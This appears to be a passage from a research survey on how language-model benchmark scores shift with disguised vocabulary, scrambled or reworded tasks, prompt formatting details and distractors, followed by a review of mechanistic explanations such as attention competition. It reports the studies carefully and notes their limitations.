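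o1-preview needed more time for disguised problems, an average of 83 seconds with unrelated words and 111 with random strings, compared with 40 for the originals. With random strings, it also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it never did with the original words. The drop was not peculiar to blocks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems from Logistics, another standard planning exercise, and 52% after a new disguise.

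### Newer models and new tasks

Later models have done much better on harder problems. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks, running an elevator and delivering packages. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. They replaced all the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings, which tests the effect of removing helpful cues without adding false ones. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a classical planning program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. A 2026 revision of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

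| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |

The middle columns give the number of tasks solved out of 360. With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the revised study's best classical planner, which solved 234. With random strings as names, Gemini solved slightly fewer than that planner, whose score stayed the same because classical planners ignore what names mean.

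Gemini 2.5 Pro's small drop is the net result of large gains in some domains and large losses in others. With random strings, it solved 7 more tasks in Blocksworld and 9 more in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools, but 13 fewer in Childsnack, which is about serving sandwiches, and 14 fewer in the elevator domain. It also used many more reasoning tokens. Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

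A model is unlikely to have seen the new tasks themselves in training, so memorised answers alone cannot explain the drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The drops may still reflect familiarity with the domains, which all come from a 2023 planning competition. Corrêa and colleagues found that the disguise does not completely remove this familiarity, as a model could recognise four of the eight domains behind the random strings.

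In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with a growing share of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model solved 27 tasks with the original names and 16 with none of them. The sample is too small to show whether each step matters. The 95% intervals for the first and last scores, 52–80% and 26–55%, overlap slightly, but McNemar's test might still find a significant difference between the two scores.

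Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. Part of it could instead come from miscopied names, because a single action name that did not belong to the disguised version made a plan fail, even if the plan was otherwise right. Malformed actions did become more common as the share of meaningless names grew, as did actions that the rules did not permit.

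### Disguised spelling in linguistics puzzles

A linguistics puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver works out the grammar from these examples and uses it to translate new ones. A model that already knows the language can skip this work. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by changing the spelling in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students.

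Simply shuffling the letters could destroy the pattern that the solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the last vowel before it. It is *-siz* after e or i, and *-suz* after o or u, so *ev* (house) gives *evsiz* (homeless) and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (unsalted). In an invented example of a safe disguise, a tester could swap e with o and i with u. The words become *ov*, *ovsuz*, *tiz* and *tizsiz*, and the rule still holds. Swapping only e with a would break up the vowel pairs and make the rule much harder to discover.

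Experts therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each puzzle, and a program used them to produce up to six disguised versions. The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised ones, at 48%. It scored 29% on a stricter measure that uses each model's worst result among the versions of each puzzle.

Some of the largest drops, between 57 and 59 points, were on puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, which are well represented in the models' training data. Among the harder puzzles, drops were generally larger for languages with more speakers, as one would expect if the disguise mainly removes the benefit of having trained on the language.

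Khouja and colleagues also deleted the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, in one case by translating an English sentence directly into Welsh. It scored 2% on the disguised questions, and 1% excluding those with yes-or-no, single-digit or single-letter answers, which are easier to guess. *Think Fast* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, describes the disguise as removing any benefit from memorisation, and these results support that description.

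To separate knowledge of a language from memory of a particular puzzle, the researchers tested some of the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they were published online. The drops were similar to those on the older puzzles, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that strange spelling itself makes the puzzles harder. In a trial with 172 people on six of the easier puzzles, scores were 5.7% lower with disguised spelling, and reasoning models' scores fell by about as much on the same puzzles (5.8%). Unusual spelling may also cause a model to split words into unhelpful tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya-23-35B, an older multilingual model, and found that forcing it to read one character at a time did not help. But this model scored below 9% even on the original puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

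### Scrambled tasks and memorised answers

The disguises described so far keep all the information a solver needs. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) instead destroys information in the tasks. When a task no longer contains enough information to solve it, a correct answer, rather than a wrong one, is suspicious.

The researchers used 20 old programming exercises from the website LeetCode, 20 new ones that the site published in March 2025, and 20 problems from MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems released in 2021. The five models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, all predate the new exercises. The researchers added typing errors, deleted random words or cut off the end of the text, each at ten levels of severity from 0.1 to 1.0. Four researchers with strong coding and mathematics skills judged that they could not understand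 any programming task above level 0.5 or any MATH problem above 0.4.

All five models solved an old exercise after its text was cut to "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The full exercise asks for a program that reverses the digits of an integer. The table gives the average results.

| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop at level 0.3 | 5% | 49% | – |
| Level at which accuracy halved | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
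| Correct answers above level 0.7 | 122 of 900 | 0 of 900 | – |

Sendyka and colleagues conclude that the models recognised old tasks from fragments and reproduced solutions from their training data, a behaviour they call eager pattern matching. To test whether the models were simply good at repairing damaged text, they wrote a new task in the style of a famous exercise about finding the median, or middle value, of two sorted lists. The new task was to say which of two lists was longer. All five models solved it when the text was intact, but when it was scrambled, three treated it as the median exercise and the other two produced unrelated programs.

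The old exercises were also easier, which could account for some of the contrast but not all of it. With intact text, the models solved an average of 61% of the old exercises and 33% of the new ones. If heavy scrambling had reduced both scores by the same proportion, the models would have given about 65 correct answers to new exercises above level 0.7. They gave none, although 900 attempts on 20 exercises are far from 900 independent observations.

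Other differences are harder to rule out. The old exercises were the first 20 in a public collection, which probably makes them unusually well known. A simple, familiar request is also easier to guess from a few words than an elaborate new one. Some of the answers needed no memory of the task. In one MATH example, the surviving text is only "Is f(x) = 3^(x²−3)". The model answered "even", meaning that f(x) = f(−x). Once it had guessed the question, it could work this out from the formula alone.

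MATH is the main difficulty for using how quickly accuracy falls under scrambling as a test of memorisation. Its problems had been public for years, yet accuracy on them halved sooner than on exercises the models could not have seen, so MATH would appear to be the least memorised of the three sets. Sendyka and colleagues point out that MATH problems are four to six times shorter than the LeetCode exercises, so the same level of scrambling may remove something essential sooner. They also report many correct answers to MATH problems at the highest levels of scrambling, which they take as evidence that the models had seen the problems.

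Correct answers to text that lacks the necessary information are better evidence of memorisation than a slow decline in accuracy. Sendyka and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to account for the other differences. A stronger experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the test items, then test both on the same scrambled items. Difficulty, length and wording could not then explain the result.

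## Prompt format, wording and code style

Deleting a colon, putting a different character between examples or rephrasing a question can change a model's score, even though none of these edits hides information or suggests a wrong answer. Such edits affect every comparison between models, because a benchmark has to present its questions in some format.

### The 76-point gap of 2023

The best-known figure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples (few-shot prompting) and a question. A program varied only the format: the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between parts of the prompt, and list markers such as (A) or [I].

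The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across the formats tried. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The often-quoted 76 points is an extreme case, the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model.

In one task, small changes to the prompt affect accuracy. The model reads a short passage and decides whether it involves a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The table gives accuracy in percent, apparently for the smaller LLaMA-2-7B in both columns.

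| Labels in the prompt | Most probable option | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| `passage:` and `answer:` | 4.3 | 61.2 |
| `passage` and `answer` | 82.6 | 33.2 |

The columns use different scoring methods. In the first, a program takes the option the model gives the highest probability. In the second, the model writes an answer and a program checks whether it begins with the correct option. Deleting the two colons raised accuracy by 78 percentage points under the first method and lowered it by 28 under the second. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 4.3% means the model systematically preferred wrong categories.

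Written answers generally produced larger spreads, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. Models lost some points because they wrote something that matched none of the options, a failure that had little to do with the task. For the two Falcon models in the study, accuracy rose and fell almost exactly with the share of answers that matched any option, right or wrong.

Trying more formats can only widen the spread. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats are therefore not comparable.

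Sclar and colleagues found no format that was good for every model. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The combined effects of small edits were also unpredictable. When the researchers made two edits in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

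### The character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models by changing only the symbol that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 symbols, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Best symbol | Worst symbol | Gap (points) |
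|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (new line) | 33.7 (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing parenthesis) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 45.6 |

The "±23%" variation in the paper's summary is the full range from lowest to highest, not a deviation in each direction. GPT-4o's gap depends mostly on one symbol, the question mark, with which it scored 33.0%. That is about four standard deviations below its average of 69.3% over all the symbols, where the standard deviation was 8.8 points.

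The gaps also varied by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 5.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.8. On CommonsenseQA, the gap was 29.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for Llama-3.1-70B, so larger models did not always have smaller gaps.

Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism using a dictionary task, in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They compared a new line with a space using feature ablation, which removes part of the prompt and measures how much the output changes. From this they calculated what they call an attention score for the correct key relative to the other keys. The score was 25% higher with a new line, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 15.59 in a paired test).

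They conclude that a good separator steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt. The measurement is consistent with that, but it covers only one model and two separators. A model that answers correctly has to depend on the correct key, so the higher attention score may partly reflect the higher accuracy. The measurement also doesn't explain why a new line has this effect.

Naming the separator in the prompt raised average scores. On MMLU, the average across separators rose from 39.8% to 42.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B gained much more on CommonsenseQA, where its average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. A higher average does not necessarily mean that the choice of separator matters less. When the prompt did not name the separator, a newline and an exclamation mark worked well across the three open-weight model families. Training a small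 Llama model on conversations with varied separators did not help, perhaps because those conversations contained no solved examples.

### One space before the answer

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines how testers handle the space after "Answer:" in multiple-choice tests. Many of these tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. A model usually has separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front of it, so the tester can either end the prompt with a space and look up the bare letters, or leave the space out and look up the letters that include one. Published studies and testing software use both methods.

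On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.47% with the bare letters and 63.93% with the space included in the letter's token. All 15 models scored higher with the second method, and the difference was significant for all but two by McNemar's test. The largest gain, more than 11 points, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The second method also improved most models' calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right.

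A likely reason is that the tokenizer joins the space to the letter in ordinary text containing "Answer: D", so the model is more familiar with that combined token after a colon. One control supports tokenization as the cause. When the options had numbers instead of letters, the space and the number were always separate tokens, so both methods gave the model the same input and scored 62.21%.

The effect was not significant when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering (69.64% against 70.11%). Placing the options before the question had a larger effect, lowering the model's score with bare letters from 61.47% to 44.52%.

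The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 67.3% on MMLU in these tests, without solved examples. In the separator experiment by Su and colleagues, it scored at most 52.0% with solved examples and the best separator. They put the examples and the question into a single message to imitate ordinary use, and did not try to get each model's best score. Some of their large gaps may therefore reflect answers in an unexpected form, as with the Falcon models, rather than a failure to answer the question.

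### What the 74.7 points in "The Wording Effect" measure

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report an average gap of 74.7 percentage points between a model's worst and best accuracy under different phrasings of the same problems. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of harder mathematics problems). The problems had about 20 rewordings each on average. Some were polite or told as a story, some were written for a farmer or a detective, and others resembled a program.

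For every model and benchmark, the study calculates three scores:

- Reported accuracy is the share of problems solved in the original wording.
- Best-case accuracy is the share solved in at least one wording, original or new.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share solved in every wording.

The 74.7 points are the difference between best-case and worst-case accuracy, averaged over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported accuracy of 93.4%, a best case of 99.2% and a worst case of 38.2%, a difference of 61 points.

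This span is very different from an ordinary drop, because no single set of reworded problems produces either extreme. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem in each wording, independently of the others. Its accuracy is 95% before and after rewording, so the drop is zero. But its chance of solving all of the original and 20 rewordings is 0.95²¹, or 34%, and its chance of solving at least one of them is almost 100%. The span is therefore 66 points, although no wording is harder than another. Real answers are not independent in this way, but the example shows that the span can be large without any drop.

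In the same paper, a single random rewording changed the result from right to wrong or the reverse on about 20% of problems, which gives a better idea of how often one rewording matters. With all the rewordings, 67.2% of problems changed at least once, and the single rewording revealed 30% of those. These figures count changes in both directions, so the net drop in accuracy would be smaller.

The effect depended strongly on the type of rewording. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, whereas splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Rewriting a problem in the style of a program made 41.2% of correct answers wrong but also corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original problems, those rates would lower accuracy by 0.412 × 80 − 0.216 × 20, or about 29 percentage points.

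#### How the rewordings were checked

One language model, Mistral Large, wrote the rewordings, and another, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. No person checked that the rewordings kept their meaning. A third model graded the answers. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that these models could share a blind spot.

One of their own examples shows how rewording could make a problem unsolvable. The original problem asks for the total thickness of four books and gives measurements, including that the third book is 5 mm thinner than the second. The published extract of the reworded version begins by asking how much thinner the third book is. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was correct to reply that it had insufficient information. For longer problems, the permitted rewordings included removing content and adding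 ambiguity.

The researchers repeated the measurement using other models for the writing, checking and grading. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, but the average span fell from 74.7 points to about 60 to 62, so up to 15 points of the original span depend on which models filled these roles. The test may also have underestimated some models. It gives Qwen3-8B only 48.0% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, although the same model scored 77.6% on much harder problems in the study by Kirtane and colleagues described below.

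Thakur and colleagues also conclude that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak ones often gain more. Much of this is because a model that solves 93% of problems has few wrong answers to correct. As a proportion of the answers that could change, Phi-4 gained more than it lost on GSM8K. Rewording broke 59% of its correct answers at least once, but corrected 88% of its wrong ones.

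### Ordinary drops from rewording

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) measured how much accuracy ordinarily drops when a problem is reworded. They took 130 high-school competition problems and produced four versions of each, with a new story and new variable names but the same numbers and answer. For example, a problem about dog walkers became one about book collectors. Language models wrote the new versions, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 34 models, and a negative drop means that accuracy rose.

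| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 79.4 | −1.8 |
| Phi-4 | 48.3 | 48.6 | −0.3 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.5 |

Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B appear in both studies. Their average accuracy hardly changed here, but their spans on MATH-Hard were 68 and 73 points. The contrast shows how much the choice of measure matters, although the two studies also used different problems and rewordings.

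Twenty-eight of the 34 models did worse on the reworded problems, so rewording probably lowers accuracy slightly on average. Most of the individual drops are too small to interpret, because an accuracy near 80% on 130 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Part of the average drop may come from the models' familiarity with the originals, all of which were public. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum.

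### Programming problems and code style

Code prompts involve further choices, such as whether to describe the task in a comment and where to leave empty lines. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 40 beginner exercises, each in five formats, from raw HTML to text with marked headings and code blocks. Each model wrote 100 programs for each exercise in each format. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs.

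| Model | Lowest format | Highest format | Raw HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 9.2 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Codex | 30.9 | 39.9 | 30.9 |
| InstructGPT | 72.0 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| ChatGPT | 88.6 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

Codex did best with the most carefully formatted text and worst with raw HTML, while the two newer models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, did best with raw HTML. ChatGPT's scores varied by 1.5 points across formats, partly because of a ceiling effect, but InstructGPT's scores had more room to vary and still differed by only 3.9 points. The exercises were public, so the newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

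In a second experiment, Shirafuji and colleagues changed how the description appeared in the Python file. Codex solved 39.9% when it was a docstring, a block of text in quotation marks, and 27.9% when every line was a comment. After comments, the model often kept writing comments and never began the program. Removing the empty lines from the docstring lowered the score to 30.8%, and adding more lowered it to 33.7%.

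Another change placed the description inside a function called `solve()`. Codex's score fell to 14.8%, partly because some programs defined the function but never ran it. When the researchers added a line that ran it, the score rose to 26.1%. The function and added line together also raised CodeGen's score, from 9.9% with the plain docstring to 17.4%.

Shirafuji and colleagues changed the variable names in programming exercises in three ways. They used long random strings, used neutral letters such as a, b and c, or swapped the existing names, so that H might stand for a width and W for a height. They report that randomised names significantly lowered Codex's success rate, which suggests that the model relied on familiar names even when the text defined each variable.

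Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, altered other parts of programming problems. They replaced the function's name with `func`, deleted keywords from the description, or removed the examples of inputs and outputs. They used a program to ensure that whenever they deleted a keyword, a similar word remained elsewhere. For example, they could delete "the list" from a task to reverse the list and return its second item, because the function's name still contained "list".

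All three changes lowered performance, including for Codex, the strongest model tested. Other replacements for the function's name, such as "action" and "XYZ", gave the same results as `func`, so the loss came from removing the original name, not from the choice of replacement.

Mouselinos and colleagues checked indirectly whether their changes preserved meaning, by comparing the probabilities Codex assigned to the original and altered texts. By this measure, renaming the function left the texts 98.5% similar, and deleting all the permitted keywords left them 95.3% similar. But a text can lose a necessary detail and remain just as plausible. Removing the examples is the most doubtful change, because an example sometimes settles what an unclear description means.

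Codex and CodeGen are old models. In the newer tests described earlier, longer but equivalent conditions and missing comments lowered scores only slightly.

### How a format can reverse a ranking

Testing every model in the same format does not make a comparison fair if the format affects the models differently. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions in four formats.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Average |
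|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 84 | 70 | 76 | 74 | 76 |
| Model Y | 80 | 79 | 77 | 80 | 79 |
| Y minus X | −4 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

A benchmark that used only format 1 would put X ahead by 4 points, but Y leads in the other three formats and averages a 3-point lead across all four. Averaging helps because the quirks of individual formats partly cancel out. If the formats are a random sample, the standard error of the average difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of formats. Here s is 5.7, so the standard error is 5.7/√4, or about 2.9 points, and Y's lead is still uncertain. With 16 formats and the same variation, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and a 3-point lead would be fairly convincing.

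In *Mind the Gap*, the order of two models depended on whether the answer letter's token included the space before it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.31% to 81.93% when it didn't, and Qwen led by 83.24% to 82.60% when it did. Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by changing the separator.

Sclar and colleagues measured how often a change of prompt format reverses the order of two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test on one format therefore can't rule out a reversal in another, because it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks,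 which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats, but they accept that one format can be enough for someone building a product around a model. That person can choose the format that suits the model. In the invented example, they would prefer X, whose best score is 84, to Y, whose best score is 80. The average is more useful when the people who write the prompts will not know which format works best.

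## Why models follow distractors

Researchers offer four main explanations for the errors described so far. Two concern what a model learned in training, one concerns how it combines the parts of a prompt, and one concerns what happens while it writes out its working. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Learned correlation | Errors follow the usual meaning of the cue, and training on exceptions reduces them |
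| Recall | Errors are most common when an altered problem still resembles a well-known one |
| Competition for attention | Errors increase as distractors take attention from the relevant text |
| Longer reasoning | A model makes more errors on the same question when it reasons for longer |

All four explanations can be true at once. In the kiwi problem, a model may have learned that school problems usually use every number, and the remark about five small kiwis may also resemble a familiar subtraction problem. Attention could carry the 5 into the answer, and writing out many steps gives the model more chances to use it.

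### Learned correlations

The cues that testers change are usually reliable in ordinary text. A function called `find_maximum` nearly always returns a maximum, and a textbook problem seldom includes a number that the solver doesn't need. Learning these patterns helps a model predict such text during training, but leads to errors when a tester breaks them.

This explanation predicts which errors models make as well as how many. The results for code agree with it, since models given a program with another program's names often chose the other program's description. Training on exceptions also helped in GSM-DC, where a small model trained with many distractors lost far less accuracy to them than one trained without any. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models showed a related tendency in their written working, where they tried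 to use all the information in the prompt. They point out that this may be desirable, because the model then considers everything it is given.

If the habit comes from training, larger models might follow a misleading cue more strongly, because they learn the patterns in their training data more thoroughly. That happened in some model families when testers swapped the names of Python's built-in functions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a test called hindsight neglect, in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. As an invented example, a $5 ticket with a 90% chance of winning $100 is a good bet even if it loses. The prompt includes correctly labelled examples that suggest the wrong rule, that a bet was good if it won. Small models scored close to chance, but larger ones scored below it because they systematically followed the wrong rule. Since the misleading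 pattern is in the prompt, this result shows how readily larger models adopt a pattern, which is not quite the same as relying on one from training.

Other results on size are mixed. Lee and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally lost less accuracy to distractors, although the two largest did about equally well. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found the opposite in the same family when the irrelevant text contained instructions that the model should not have followed. It suggests that more capable models may be more likely to follow any instruction they read. Both results could be true, since a larger model may be better at judging relevance and also more responsive to instructions.

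The link to training is still an inference because developers have not published the training data for most of these models. Without that data, researchers cannot count how often a cue and the right answer appeared together, or check whether models trained on more exceptions make fewer errors.

### Recall of familiar problems

Recall is a narrower explanation. A model recognises a particular problem and gives its usual solution, even though the tester has changed the question. This seems to be why some models treated a new exercise about two lists as the famous one about finding the median of two lists.

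Gema and colleagues tested recall with trivial questions worded like well-known puzzles. One, based on the birthday paradox, a standard exercise in probability, describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The set has 812 such questions, with up to seven other mathematical puzzles as distractors.

When the prompt set how long the models should reason, accuracy tended to rise with the number of distractors, most clearly for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of 2025. It should have fallen if distractors only confused the models. Gema and colleagues conclude that the extra puzzles made the famous one harder to recognise, so the models paid more attention to the actual question. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, models often named the paradox at the start and then tried to apply its complicated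 solution. The researchers could not read o3's reasoning, so for that model the explanation rests on the scores alone. There were also 92 questions without distractors, against 180 at each of the other levels, so the comparison may not be strictly paired.

Recall can't explain errors on problems that have no familiar original. The supermarket problems in GSM-DC came from a random generator, and distractors still lowered accuracy on them. Recall can also help a model, and the disguised words in Mystery Blocksworld may have lowered scores partly by making recall harder.

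### Competition for attention

A language model contains many attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token it is working on, a head gives every available token a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax formula:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and wᵢ is its share of the attention. The sum in the denominator covers all the tokens, so the shares add up to 1, and a higher score for one token leaves less attention for the others.

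Suppose one relevant token has a score of 3 and ten distractor tokens have a score of 1 each. Since e³ is 20.1 and 10 × e¹ is 27.2, the relevant token gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 27.2), or 42.5% of the weight. If the distractors resemble the relevant token more closely and score 2 each, they contribute 10 × e² = 73.9, and the relevant token's share falls to 21.4%. If a thousand unrelated tokens with a score of −5 each replace the distractors, the relevant token gets 74.9%. On this account, a few closely related distractors can do more harm than a long stretch of unrelated text, which agrees with many of the results for documents and logic problems.

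The scores in this example are invented, and a real model has many attention heads that score the same tokens differently. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and the later layers work on information that earlier layers have already mixed. A head can also give a high weight to a token that contributes little to the answer. Attention to a distractor might even help a model reject it.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured attention in five small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. The rest of the text was either neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or competing sentences that were also about secret codes. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96% even at 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences in the same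 positions, it scored between 11% and 21% on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu selected the eight heads that attended most to the relevant sentence in a short prompt, then measured how much attention they gave that sentence in each longer prompt. In 126,473 trials with texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, this measure explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right code fell, depending on the model. The length of the text explained only 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until the relevant sentence's share of attention dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell steeply.

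Most of the failures, however, came from contradictions. The competing sentences drew on only 51 nouns, so a text often gave two or more codes for the same river, with nothing to indicate which was correct. These rival codes make the answer uncertain, so they are not distractors in the sense used here. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a rival code and 25% to 52% with at least one. The longest texts contained about 50 rivals on average, so a model choosing among the codes at random would be right about 2% of the time.

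Sentences about the codes of other things did little harm in the shorter texts, where Liu could examine them separately. Without rival codes, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, partly because there was little loss to explain. Liu's measurements therefore support the attention account mainly when the evidence conflicts. They are also correlational, as Liu acknowledges, because the experiment did not test whether changing the attention would change the answer.

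### Length without competition

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that irrelevant text hurts performance even when a model cannot attend to it, so competition is not the whole explanation. They separated the information in a problem from the question with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens. At that length, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

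Accuracy also fell when the added tokens were blank spaces, though not for every model and task. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and Claude 3.5 lost 6.0, while Gemini gained 6.2. More surprisingly, accuracy fell even when the added tokens were masked so that the model could not attend to them. Masking left only the original problem and question, with a large gap between their positions.

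Liu reproduced the drop but disputes the interpretation. In the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens cost Qwen2.5-1.5B 46 points, while leaving the same neutral text visible cost nothing. Liu attributes the loss to the gap in positions, which a model never encounters in training. A smaller test on MMLU, with 4,096 tokens and the same model, also suggests that blank spaces are a poor stand-in for neutral text:

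| Added material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces, visible | 36.0% |

Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Length itself may therefore hurt performance somewhat on tasks that require more than looking up a fact, and the masking experiments do not show how much.

### Experiments that change the model

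Researchers can test a cause more directly by switching off part of a model and running it again. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts with the observation that a model becomes more likely to produce any token that has appeared in its prompt, even a random one. For instance, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. The paper calls this contextual entrainment. It often made a word 10 to 100 times as probable, but the starting probability was usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

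Niu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B name a country's capital after reading a sentence about another country's capital. The sentence moved the city it named from an average rank of 1,757 to 37.5 in the model's list of likely next tokens. Using a search procedure, they found a small set of 36 attention heads responsible for the effect. When they set the output of these heads to zero, the city's average rank moved back to 1,290. Switching off the heads had little effect on the model's other abilities, such as arithmetic and translation.

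This is good evidence that particular heads carry information from a distractor towards the answer, but not that the distractor changes the model's top answer. The added sentence made the wrong city more likely, but the correct capital's average rank was 1.00 with and without it. The experiment also differs from the softmax example because the prompt contains no relevant passage for the distractor to compete with. The correct capital comes from the model's training, and the effect looks more like copying than a loss of attention to the evidence.

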